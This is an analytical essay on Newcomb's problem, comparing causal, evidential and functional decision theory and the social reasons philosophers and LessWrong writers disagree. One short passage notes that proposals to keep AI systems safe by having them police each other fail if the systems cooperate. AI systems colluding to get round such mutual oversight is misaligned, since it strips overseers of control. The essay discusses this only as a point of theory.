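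In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the most explicit recent attempt to compare theories by results. He complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as "heuristic devices", and that they call one theory better than another without saying what counts as doing well. These criticisms are fair to much of the philosophical literature, but less fair to Everitt and MacDermott, who both define their graphs and interventions exactly.

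Sjölander's own measure is the average payoff if a policymaker could make everyone follow a given theory. Let x be the visible sum and z the large one. Switching people from EDT to CDT gains each of them x, but it may also make the predictor more likely to forecast two-boxing. If Δ is the increase in that probability, the switch costs an average of z × Δ. CDT therefore does better when

Δ < x / z

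which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If it can read a program's decision theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. Even if Δ is only one percentage point, EDT does better by $9,000. The result depends on how the predictor would respond to a change of theory, which we can't tell from its accuracy alone.

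Causal theorists can accept all of these figures. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells answers "why ain'cha rich?" as other two-boxers have, by attributing the one-boxers' winnings to better opportunities. A builder can give her program a better opportunity, a full box, but someone already standing in front of the boxes can't change what is in them.

The results also depend on whose goals we measure. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals for keeping AI systems safe by having them police each other. These proposals rely on the systems not cooperating, so an overseer might prefer programs that follow CDT even if another theory would better serve the programs' own goals.

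### Agents that plan and learn

Most AI research models an agent as separate from its environment, so the environment can respond only to what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues note that this model works for a chess program but not for an agent whose source code other systems can read. They therefore extended CDT and EDT to agents that are part of their environment and act repeatedly. They found one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT, depending on whether the agent treats only its next act or its whole plan as evidence.

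A small bet shows the difference. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor has already filled Newcomb's boxes and you will choose tomorrow. Leaving your plans aside, you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. Today you can pay $55 for a bet that pays $100 if a weighted coin lands heads. The coin has a 60% chance of heads if the boxes contain the million and 40% if they don't.

Accepting the bet is no evidence about the million, so if you count only that act as evidence, you put heads at 50% and expect to lose $5. If you also count your plan to take one box tomorrow however the coin lands, the million is 99% likely and heads 59.8% likely, so you expect to gain $4.80. EDT therefore has versions that give conflicting recommendations, as CDT does after Egan's counterexamples. CDT doesn't need a second version for this bet, because tomorrow's choice can't affect today's coin.

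Other AI systems learn from rewards, without reasoning about evidence or causes. A simple reinforcement learner estimates the average reward for each act, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. What it learns in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor foresees these random trials. Suppose the predictor responds only to the learner's general policy, and the learner nearly always takes one box. When it tries both, it will usually find the million and receive $1,001,000, so it will learn to take both. If the predictor foresees every trial, the learner will get about $1,000 when it tries both boxes, so it will learn to take one.

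In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, James Bell and colleagues (2021) studied reinforcement learners facing predictors that respond to the learner's policy. They proved that these learners can settle only on a policy that is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. In some environments, the learners never settle on a policy. The result resembles Jeffrey's argument about last-moment slips, and it shows that training an AI system on rewards can produce two-boxing even where one-boxing would earn more.

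### Paying to avoid your own choice

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer argued in 2021 that a follower of CDT can end up making a purchase that loses money on average. In their example, a seller offers you two closed boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has already predicted what you will do and put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

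The seller can't have predicted that you would buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3, and you must think at least one of them has a 50% or greater chance of containing it. CDT values that box at no less than 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so it recommends buying. But the box you buy contains money only if the seller was wrong, which happens 25% of the time, so your expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents. EDT uses that 25% chance to value the boxes and recommends keeping your money.

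Now suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. You know that if it goes ahead you will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying her. You then lose 20 cents for certain, although you could have lost nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

Schwarz has suggested that causal theorists accept only ratifiable acts, and that when there are none, you should stay in a stable state of indecision. That doesn't help here. No act is ratifiable, because once you choose a box you should expect it to be empty, and if you choose neither you should expect both to be full. If you remained equally inclined towards the two boxes, each would still seem worth at least 50 cents, so you would still want to buy.

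A causal theorist can answer that paying on Monday is sensible because you can't control what you will do on Tuesday. If you could bind yourself for free to buy nothing, CDT would recommend that instead. Kydland and Prescott's governments face the same problem, and most economists take it as a reason to adopt binding rules, not as a refutation of the decision theory the governments use. You could also toss a coin to pick a box. If the seller can't foresee how it lands, she will be right at most half the time, and you will make at least 50 cents on average.

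The coin is a good reply for people, but a weaker one for a program whose random numbers the seller can reproduce. The appeal to binding rules explains why CDT recommends paying on Monday, but doesn't defend buying on Tuesday. A friend who could see into Newcomb's opaque box would always tell you to take both boxes. Here she would tell you to buy whichever box was full, but you don't know which that is, so neither purchase dominates buying nothing. You can therefore reject CDT's advice about the seller, as you can its advice about Egan's button, and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

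EDT may have a similar problem. Wells argues that in a different case, its followers foreseeably end up poorer for no good reason.

### Publication norms or a different question

AI conferences favour theorems, algorithms and measurable improvements. Researchers can produce these more easily by asking which program earns more than by asking which choice is rational, because earnings can be measured. A young researcher interested in Newcomb's problem therefore has a career reason to turn it into a design problem, even without any hostility to two-boxing.

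But publication norms alone don't explain the difference from philosophy. Economists also prize theorems, and most still treat defection as the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz wrote *Program Equilibrium* as economics and published it in a game theory journal. He got cooperation by changing what the players choose and what they can observe.

AI researchers sometimes say they have changed the question. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a machine learning paper, describes most work on Newcomb's problem as addressing a "normative, philosophical question" about cooperating with an exact copy. It instead studies how programs might learn to cooperate with similar opponents. Oesterheld has worked on both questions. He and Conitzer criticised CDT in a philosophy journal, and Duclaux and colleagues credit him and other co-authors with a model of games in which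 programs see how similar they are. This suggests the same researcher may ask different questions for different audiences.

When researchers with technical training do ask what a person should choose, they don't all favour one box. Pearl rejects EDT outright. Neal, a statistician, thinks CDT is right in every version of Newcomb's problem, and Everitt and colleagues leave the question open. This is too small a group to show how AI researchers would vote, and some of them work in statistics as much as in AI. But their views give no sign that mathematical training by itself leads to one-boxing.

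Philosophers and AI researchers probably differ mostly because they are answering different questions, and publication norms help explain why AI researchers prefer theirs. A survey could test this explanation by asking both groups which program they would submit to a predictor that can read it, and what they would do if the boxes were already filled. If the explanation is right, the two groups should largely agree about the program, even if they still disagree about the boxes.

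## The challenge from the AI safety community

Many AI researchers avoid the philosophers' dispute by asking which program to build. Writers on LessWrong address it directly, holding that one-boxing is rational even for someone already standing in front of the filled boxes. They developed functional decision theory (FDT) to explain why. Few if any academic decision theorists have adopted FDT, but its history is useful evidence about how philosophy treats challengers. A journal rejected the main paper on FDT, and one of the referees later published his objections.

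### Yudkowsky's argument from winning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, made his best-known case for one-boxing in a 2008 blog post, where he acknowledged that most decision theorists took both boxes. He said he blogged because he wrote very slowly in any other format. He had worked out a theory that supported one-boxing, but writing it up would take a small book, and he didn't think that was worth his time unless someone would accept it as a doctoral thesis. His readers therefore read the case against two-boxing well before they could examine the theory behind it.

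His main principle was that rational agents should win. He wanted to look at who leaves with the most money and work back from there to what is reasonable, rather than decide what is reasonable first and then ask whether reasonable people get rich. He rejected the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. He agreed that a being that gave money only to people with a certain gene would be unfair, but argued that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you choose, not to how you came to choose it. In his view, you should never have to envy someone for her choice alone, because you could have made it too.

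A two-boxer can answer that she envies the one-boxer's full box but not the one-boxer's choice. This is the old, unresolved dispute over "why ain'cha rich?", and Yudkowsky admitted that his post didn't refute causal decision theory (CDT).

His more original argument concerned AI systems that can rewrite their own code. A system that follows CDT and expects to meet such predictors will rewrite itself to take one box, for the same reason that CDT recommends building a program that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that the correct theory should recommend its own use. They report that Joyce accepts the consequence and thinks a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way. That seems a respectable answer, since a theory of which act to choose need not be the best theory to install in yourself.

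Several people developed the promised theory in stages. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. Under it, you choose the plan that looks best by the probabilities you had before you observed anything, and then carry it out. In 2010, the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Under that theory, you choose as if you were determining the result of a computation that an accurate predictor also carries out. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, contributed some of the test cases. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and say that much of it came from unpublished discussions.

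### How FDT works

Under FDT, you treat your way of deciding as a mathematical function. To evaluate an act, you suppose that the function has that act as its output, instead of just supposing that you perform it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, you choose the act a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the payoff, x is what you have observed, P is your beliefs and G is a graph of what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, the function affects both your act and the prediction, as the decision rule does in MacDermott and colleagues' graph. FDT therefore gives each choice the same value as evidential decision theory (EDT) does.

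FDT parts company with both older theories when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. You look, and the million is there. CDT and EDT both tell you to take everything. Under FDT, you instead ask which output would have served you best on average, assuming that you take both boxes whenever the second is empty:

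- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares think you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million in the other box. They grant that this looks strange, but compare it with a case from Derek Parfit in which you are dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you are going to pay her $1,000 in town. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing according to either CDT or EDT, so if you follow either theory, the driver foresees that you won't pay and leaves you to die. Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider inconsistent. But people may judge the cases differently because most think you owe the driver something, unlike the predictor, to whom you owe nothing.

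A case from Soares and Fallenstein separates FDT from EDT. Termites in your house would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether you have them sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends it. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. FDT recommends refusing because, if the probability of termites is p, people who would pay lose $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, while people who would refuse lose only $1,000,000p.

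| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both | Both | One box |
| Parfit's driver, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| The termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Blackmail by someone who predicts you well | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The last verdict depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly targets people who would refuse to pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. They calculate that if the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

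### Supposing that mathematics were different

A mathematical function can't give a different output for the same input, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. But to compare two acts, a follower of FDT has to suppose that her function gives an output it doesn't give, and then work out what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to define this kind of supposition. They assume that someone supplies the graph G, and say that working out such graphs from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

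This gap matters because FDT's verdicts depend on where the arrows go. FDT's proponents draw an arrow from the function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none from the function to the disease in the medical cases. Both choices are sensible, but without a general method they rest only on the proponents' judgement. Soares and Levinstein face this problem with Egan's psychopath button. They say there are several ways to model the case under FDT, and pick one in which the outputs of your decision procedure help determine whether you are a psychopath.

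Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But a mathematician is unsure about an open conjecture, whereas someone who has finished deliberating under FDT is nearly certain of her function's output. Their better reply is that in a deterministic world, CDT also requires you to consider acts that the past and the laws of nature rule out. Ahmed's bets show that causal theorists have real trouble with this. Still, philosophers have detailed theories of what would follow if an ordinary event had gone differently, but no comparable theories of what would follow if an arithmetical fact were different.

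### The referee's report

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post by Schwarz, is an edited version of the report he wrote for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it.

Schwarz thinks FDT is false, but he gives separate reasons for not recommending the paper. He calls the theory's advice about blackmail "insane", but says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals anyway. He thinks a paper deserves publication if it makes a significant point, is clear, places itself correctly in the literature and supports its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper made a significant point but met none of the other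 conditions.

Schwarz's longest complaint was that the paper switched between two definitions of FDT. One was based on what would happen if you took one box, and the other on what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose you can see that the second box is empty. You would get nothing if you took only that box, but if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised dropping the first definition and building the theory on the second.

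That would still leave the problem of impossible suppositions. He pointed out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square. He also asked whether FDT's answers to other problems stay fixed when we suppose a different answer to one. If they don't, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in a different situation. And he doubted the paper's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, because the theorem requires your beliefs to remain coherent under the supposition.

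Schwarz also objected to the repeated claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Someone already facing blackmail does much better by paying $1 than by accepting ruin. People known to follow FDT will receive fewer threats and so may do better over a lifetime, but that is a different measure. FDT's proponents had limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz could find no neutral definition of fairness by which FDT always wins.

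A footnote in the public version of the paper supports him. It describes someone who punishes anyone for acting as a copy of an FDT agent would. Followers of FDT always lose this game, while others may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair, but they say they have no general way to turn an unfair problem into a fair equivalent.

Finally, Schwarz complained that the paper did not mention two close predecessors, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that its criticisms of CDT and EDT were mostly unoriginal or mistaken. Ahmed and Price, for example, had argued that the medical cases would have to be very unusual to count against EDT.

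### How far to trust a two-boxer's account

Schwarz defends CDT and says he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, though he admires many of Yudkowsky's other posts. So he had some reason to judge the paper harshly. But readers can check most of his complaints against MIRI's public version, which differs in places from the one he refereed. It contains the undefined supposition and the claims to outperform other theories. The complaint about predecessors holds up less well. The public version omits Fisher and Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, but it cites a later article by Gauthier, along with work by Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Gary Drescher and Dai. It also accepts that EDT can handle the standard smoking case, and recommends that philosophers stop using that case.

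Schwarz denies that the journal rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He mainly blames its lack of clarity and accuracy, and thinks a journal could probably have published it after a few more rounds of revision. His denial is weaker evidence than his specific objections, because he knows his own reasons better than the editors' and people don't always notice their own biases. Lewis's report about hiring has the same weakness.

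To show bias, we would need to know whether Schwarz would have been as strict with an equally unfinished defence of CDT. An undefined central operation would be a flaw in any paper, but a referee who likes a theory's conclusions may be more willing to let a paper leave a hard problem for later. Because leading journals reject nearly everything, the rejection by itself is almost no evidence either way.

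### The paper that a leading journal accepted

We can compare this outcome with that of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on the same theory. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. MIRI announced in *New paper* (2017) that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case the pair considered. It reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, which filled thirty pages of the May 2020 issue (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

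The 2017 conference version takes its title from an old story about a man who flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death and finds Death waiting for him there. In one case, taken from Ahmed, Death has already predicted which city you will be in and never makes a mistake. You value survival at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a coin whose toss Death can't foresee. The coin gives you an even chance of escaping, so buying it is worth $499. Under CDT, you treat Death's location as independent of your choice, so at least one city always looks worth $500 or more, and you decline the coin and die.

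Their own case adds a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods.

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on Olympus, so dominance rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever you go, so either city will get you nothing, while Olympus will get you $500. FDT and EDT both recommend the climb. A causal theorist can say that this is just Newcomb's problem with a different story, since dominance again conflicts with a reliable prediction. But the case makes two-boxing reasoning look worse, because here that reasoning doesn't guarantee $1,000.

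The *Journal of Philosophy*'s decision to publish the paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that philosophy journals exclude FDT or work from MIRI. It doesn't show that outsiders get equal treatment, because Levinstein had training and contacts that Yudkowsky lacked. The paper may also have been better. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a fuller theory of impossible suppositions and of when two procedures count as similar. Their 2017 abstract called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal", and the published abstract drops that word.

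The publication of FDT's predecessors is also evidence against exclusion. Gauthier's article appeared in *Ethics* in 1994, Meacham's in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010 and Spohn's in *Synthese* in 2012. A commenter on Schwarz's post mentions an earlier one, by John Leslie in *Mind* in 1991. Leslie argued that if you have a perfect clone and kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too, and he applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. Philosophers could read such arguments in good journals for decades, but most specialists continued to favor taking both boxes.

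### MacAskill's bomb

In 2019 Carl Shulman encouraged the philosopher Will MacAskill to write down why academics disagreed with LessWrong's one-boxing majority. Shulman, himself a one-boxer, had earlier asked LessWrong to explain that majority. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill says he is not much of a decision theorist and apologises that the piece is rougher than one he would submit to a journal.

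His main example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, planning to put a bomb in the left box only if it forecast that you would take the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying that it forecast you would take the right box, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person alive, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

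Under FDT, you take the left box. If your decision procedure led you to take it, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the bomb out, saving you $100. Judged before the prediction, this is a good policy unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But you are choosing after the prediction, when you know that you will burn if you take the left box. FDT therefore violates a principle MacAskill proposes, that when you are certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one.

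Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, replied in the first comment that a decision problem should specify how people come to face it. He argued that we can then judge a policy by its average result over everyone who enters the situation, and that taking the left box comes out best. He added that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for several theories, and that updateless decision theory defines success more exactly, as the highest expected value according to your initial probabilities.

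MacAskill had worried that this standard would make you ignore what you learn. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, surely you should now have hummus. Demski answered that the best initial plan is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer, so the theory gives the right answer here. His reply doesn't resolve the bomb case, where the best initial plan requires you to do something you know will kill you.

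Schwarz reached the same point with one of his commenters. He conceded that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population. He thought it fairer to compare the theories' results in each situation, however people got into it, but admitted that he couldn't prove this. Most of the argument depends on which standard we choose, because FDT tends to win if we average over how people come to face a problem, while CDT tends to win if we take the problem as given.

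MacAskill's other objections don't depend on that choice. A predictor might rely on nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. It wouldn't be running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT would presumably tell you to take both boxes. Since most realistic predictors work like this, a theory designed to support one-boxing would seldom recommend it. There may also be no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same sums as ours only if the sign means "positive" there.

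Both critics think CDT can capture what is attractive about FDT. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate characters as well as acts, so that defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperative person. Schwarz would build agents that follow CDT but care about others. If you care about your copy's winnings as much as your own in a prisoner's dilemma, then under CDT you should cooperate. Defenders of FDT object that changing what people want changes the problem instead of solving it. That is true, but Schwarz's proposal is still a fair answer to anyone who recommends FDT because it would make people better off in the real world.

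### The exchange in 2025 and 2026

The argument has gone on mostly online. Later posts that link to MacAskill's critique include one from August 2025, whose title attributes criticism of FDT to confusion about Newcomb-like problems, and one from July 2026, whose title proposes reframing the approach as "commitment theory".

The harshest recent attack, the June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, comes from a writer who sympathises with the community. It puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero. The writer originally made an exception for Levinstein, the theory's academic co-author, but later added a correction saying that he doesn't accept it either. These claims are one person's impression rather than the result of a survey.

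The essay also makes a new argument. Suppose one predictor tests you for a gene correlated with two-boxing, another simulates you, and the two always make the same forecast. FDT recommends two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second, but the writer thinks it can't matter which of them filled the box. A similar objection applies to CDT. Suppose the simulator is replaced by someone who watches you choose and then fills the box, and whose decisions always match the gene test's forecasts. CDT recommends one-boxing against the watcher and two-boxing against the gene test. Only EDT gives the same recommendation in both cases, so a defender of CDT should be wary of the writer's principle.

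Two technical papers from 2026 take FDT or its standard of success more seriously without endorsing the theory. Neal calls FDT an interesting alternative, although he supports CDT in every case he examines. He suggests the two sides should argue about a simpler problem about whether to smoke, in which a lesion causes cancer and also affects the decision rule you use. He thinks FDT should recommend smoking there, as CDT does, because other people's decisions make no difference to you. If so, FDT's defenders would have to explain what changes between that case and Newcomb's problem.

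Sjölander shows that we can't rank decision theories by average payoff without further assumptions, so neither side can settle the dispute just by comparing average winnings. One reason is the problem of fairness again: following a theory may affect your payoff directly, and not only through what you choose.

Nobody has published an accepted general method for FDT's impossible suppositions, and the central problem that Yudkowsky and Soares identified in 2017 therefore remains.

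### Social pressures on LessWrong

LessWrong had several of the features that might entrench a theory in a university department. Yudkowsky founded the site, wrote its most influential essays and helped to invent its favoured theory. MIRI employed him, paid for the research and publicised the results. A MIRI researcher who came to accept CDT would have been undermining one of the institute's main proposals, and might have hesitated to say so, as a student might hesitate to contradict a supervisor. There is no evidence that anyone suffered for accepting CDT. But most posts on the subject argued for one-boxing or took it for granted, so readers might well have learned the case for two-boxing only from its opponents.

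The site's writers also published without referees. This let people outside universities develop unusual ideas quickly, and critics such as Demski's opponents could reply in public within hours. But nobody had to define terms or cite earlier work before posting, and several of Schwarz's complaints concern faults that a referee would normally make authors fix early.

Votes hint at how LessWrong treats dissent. The June 2026 attack on FDT scored −13 there but +7 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site. A 2023 post calling Yudkowsky "Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" scored −17 on LessWrong and +46 on the forum. LessWrong scores aren't generally lower, since the "commitment theory" post got 61 points there and only 3 on the forum. However, both unpopular posts had insulting titles, so readers may have objected to their tone. The scores show that LessWrong readers dislike harsh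 criticism of the site's founder and his theory, but not that they would dislike polite criticism.

The readers' confidence is more striking. Shulman asked them how sure they were that one-boxing is right, and most of those who answered said 99% or higher. About 77% were at least 80% sure. At the time, specialists who picked a side favoured two-boxing by 19 to 8. To get from those odds to 99%, a reader would have needed arguments about 235 times as likely to turn up if one-boxing is right as if it is wrong, and few philosophical arguments are that strong. Most readers presumably gave the specialists' opinion little weight, either because they trusted their own judgement or because everyone around them agreed.

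Philosophers may be overconfident too. In 2009, 20 of the 27 specialists who picked a side said they accepted their answer, and seven said they leaned towards it. The one-boxers were at least as firm as the two-boxers. But "accept" could mean much less than 99% confidence, and Shulman's poll covered only readers who chose to answer, so we can't tell which community is more certain.

LessWrong's one-boxers weren't all repeating Yudkowsky, either. Schwarz's 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT recommends. Many said they would also take one box if both were transparent, because being committed to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there. This reasoning is close to FDT, and there is no sign that they got it from LessWrong. So Yudkowsky may have organised and strengthened an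 intuition that many people already have, and people who had it may have been more likely to join the site.

The reader who suspected groupthink was not the community's only dissenter. Another commenter on Shulman's post had become more sympathetic to the two-boxers' complaint about fairness after reading the philosophical literature. Supporters of the timeless and updateless theories also disagreed with each other. One commenter on MacAskill's critique prefers the updateless theory but said that one version of the bomb argument works, at least for humans.

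In the same discussion in 2013, a defender of timeless decision theory made a prediction that we can now partly check. He suggested that philosophers took both boxes because two-boxing had the only good technical theory. If they saw a good enough account of the alternative, they might convert in large numbers, which would show that no other motive had been holding them back. The *Journal of Philosophy* published an account of the alternative in 2020, and no mass conversion has followed. He could blame social pressure, or the fact that the account still lacks its central definition. Specialists would say that they read the argument and found it unconvincing.

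## Whether a social explanation would discredit the majority view

Two-boxers and one-boxers have each suggested that the other side's opinion comes from its social surroundings. Even if that is true, it isn't obvious that this should count against the opinion. Whether it should depends partly on how much weight a majority deserves. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Hilary Kornblith disagree about this, and both use Newcomb's problem as an example.

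### Kelly's student

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly asks what you should do when your epistemic peers, people as able, careful and well informed as you, reach the opposite conclusion. He answers that once you have examined the arguments thoroughly, their disagreement alone is no reason to change your mind.

Kelly imagines three ways in which everyone might come to agree about Newcomb's problem. Someone might find an ingenious argument that converts one side. A tyrant might kill all the one-boxers, in which case the agreement would not be evidence for two-boxing. Or everyone who studied the problem might just happen to find the existing case for one-boxing more convincing. In that last scenario, a student would read the same arguments as a student in our world but meet only one-boxers. Kelly doubts that she should reach a different view from our student, because she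 can work out that equally able people might have found the case for two-boxing convincing.

He also worries about counting the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because they drive more recklessly on average, but if it knew how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from her age. Similarly, if you have read the arguments that persuaded the specialists, perhaps you shouldn't also count the fact that they were persuaded. Kelly doesn't think this point is decisive. The comparison is also imperfect, because you have to judge the strength of an argument rather than measure it directly, and other people's judgements are a check on yours. In later work Kelly accepted that peers' opinions carry some weight, though less when the peers have influenced each other.

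### Kornblith's lapels

Kornblith replies with an example from David Christensen. You are at dinner with 17 other people, all as good at arithmetic as you, and everyone works out each person's share of the bill. The other 17 agree on a figure that differs from yours. You should conclude that you made the mistake, even before you see anyone's working. Kornblith thinks the same goes for an expert in decision theory whose colleagues overwhelmingly disagree with her. He sets aside the case where she has a new argument that they haven't considered. That exception might once have covered the inventors of functional decision theory, but it helps them less now that other specialists have read their work.

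As for Kelly's imaginary world, Kornblith thinks we should ask how easily a consensus could have been different. Fashion experts may agree about the right width for lapels, but in a few years they will agree on another width. Mathematicians agree that Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. Gödel might never have found his proof, but mathematicians would have needed very different abilities to read it and agree that it was mistaken.

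Kornblith groups decision theory with mathematics because formal fields tend to begin in disagreement and then converge. At the end of the nineteenth century, for example, some logic textbooks still defended the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Kornblith therefore takes the "emerging consensus" on two-boxing as strong evidence that two-boxing is right.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, attacks a principle that often lies behind such arguments, that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Philosophers disagree about this principle too. If your peers are evenly split over it, applying it to itself should lower your confidence in it to 50%. Its opponents reject that step as well, so you have to split the difference again, to 25%, and so on towards zero. You could stop this by not applying the principle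 to itself, but then you could just as well not apply it to your view of Newcomb's problem. Weatherson later decided that his argument undermines one motivation for the principle, not the principle itself. In any case, the dinner example needs only the weaker claim that other people's opinions count for something, which his argument does not undermine.

Even if a dissenting specialist should defer to the majority, she needn't stop arguing. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, separates the question of what is most probably true given all your evidence, including other people's opinions, from the question of what the arguments support by themselves. She could answer "two boxes" to the first and "one box" to the second. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, suggests that philosophers can develop and defend a theory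 without believing it, as some scientists may do with theories about unobservable things. It would also be a loss if dissenters fell silent. If the ten or so one-boxing specialists in the 2020 survey had all deferred, the majority would have risen from 78% to 100% of those who picked a side, but nobody would have learned anything new about the problem.

### Whether the question is like a theorem

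Kornblith's evidence for a consensus is thin. It comes from a footnote in which Kelly described the shift towards two-boxing as "my sense" and then set it aside. Kornblith also says that decision theorists were evenly divided when Nozick first published the problem, but Nozick had asked friends and students. Philosophy undergraduates were still evenly divided in 2009. So some of the apparent shift may just be the difference between specialists in decision theory and other people.

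The majority is also smaller than the ones in Kornblith's examples. Specialists who picked a side in 2020 divided about 35 to 10, compared with 17 to 1 at the dinner. They also agree more about what to do than about why. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer arrives at a new causal theory, according to which rational people create the most wealth in the long run but don't necessarily end up with the most. Kornblith describes experts in formal fields converging as the theory improves, whereas most specialists in decision theory settled on two-boxing and then proposed more and more versions of the theory behind it.

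Some parts of decision theory are like mathematics, and both sides accept Joyce's theorem and the arithmetic of expected utility. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) asks why decision theory doesn't "simply settle the matter", and turns to how to divide up the possible states. With Savage's formula, the recommended act depends on that division, and no theorem establishes which division or which rule is right. Anyone can test the gambler's fallacy by tossing coins and counting the results, but we have no neutral test for Newcomb's problem, because the two sides don't agree that winnings are a fair one.

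Beebee argues that many philosophical disputes end with the two sides disagreeing about which drawbacks are worth accepting. Her example is a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis in which Argle thinks that holes are material objects and Bargle doesn't. They agree that Argle's theory is economical and that it conflicts with common sense, but not on whether the economy justifies the conflict. The dispute over Newcomb's problem looks similar. Two-boxers accept that they will predictably leave with less, and one-boxers accept that they will give up $1,000 whatever the other box contains, but they disagree about which drawback is worse.

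David Lewis also thought that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively, though he added that "Gödel and Gettier may have done it". So he regarded Kornblith's model of a robust consensus as a rare exception. But in a 1989 letter that Beebee quotes, he wrote that when philosophers reach an impasse, whoever is right typically knows it. That doesn't help an outsider find out which side is right.

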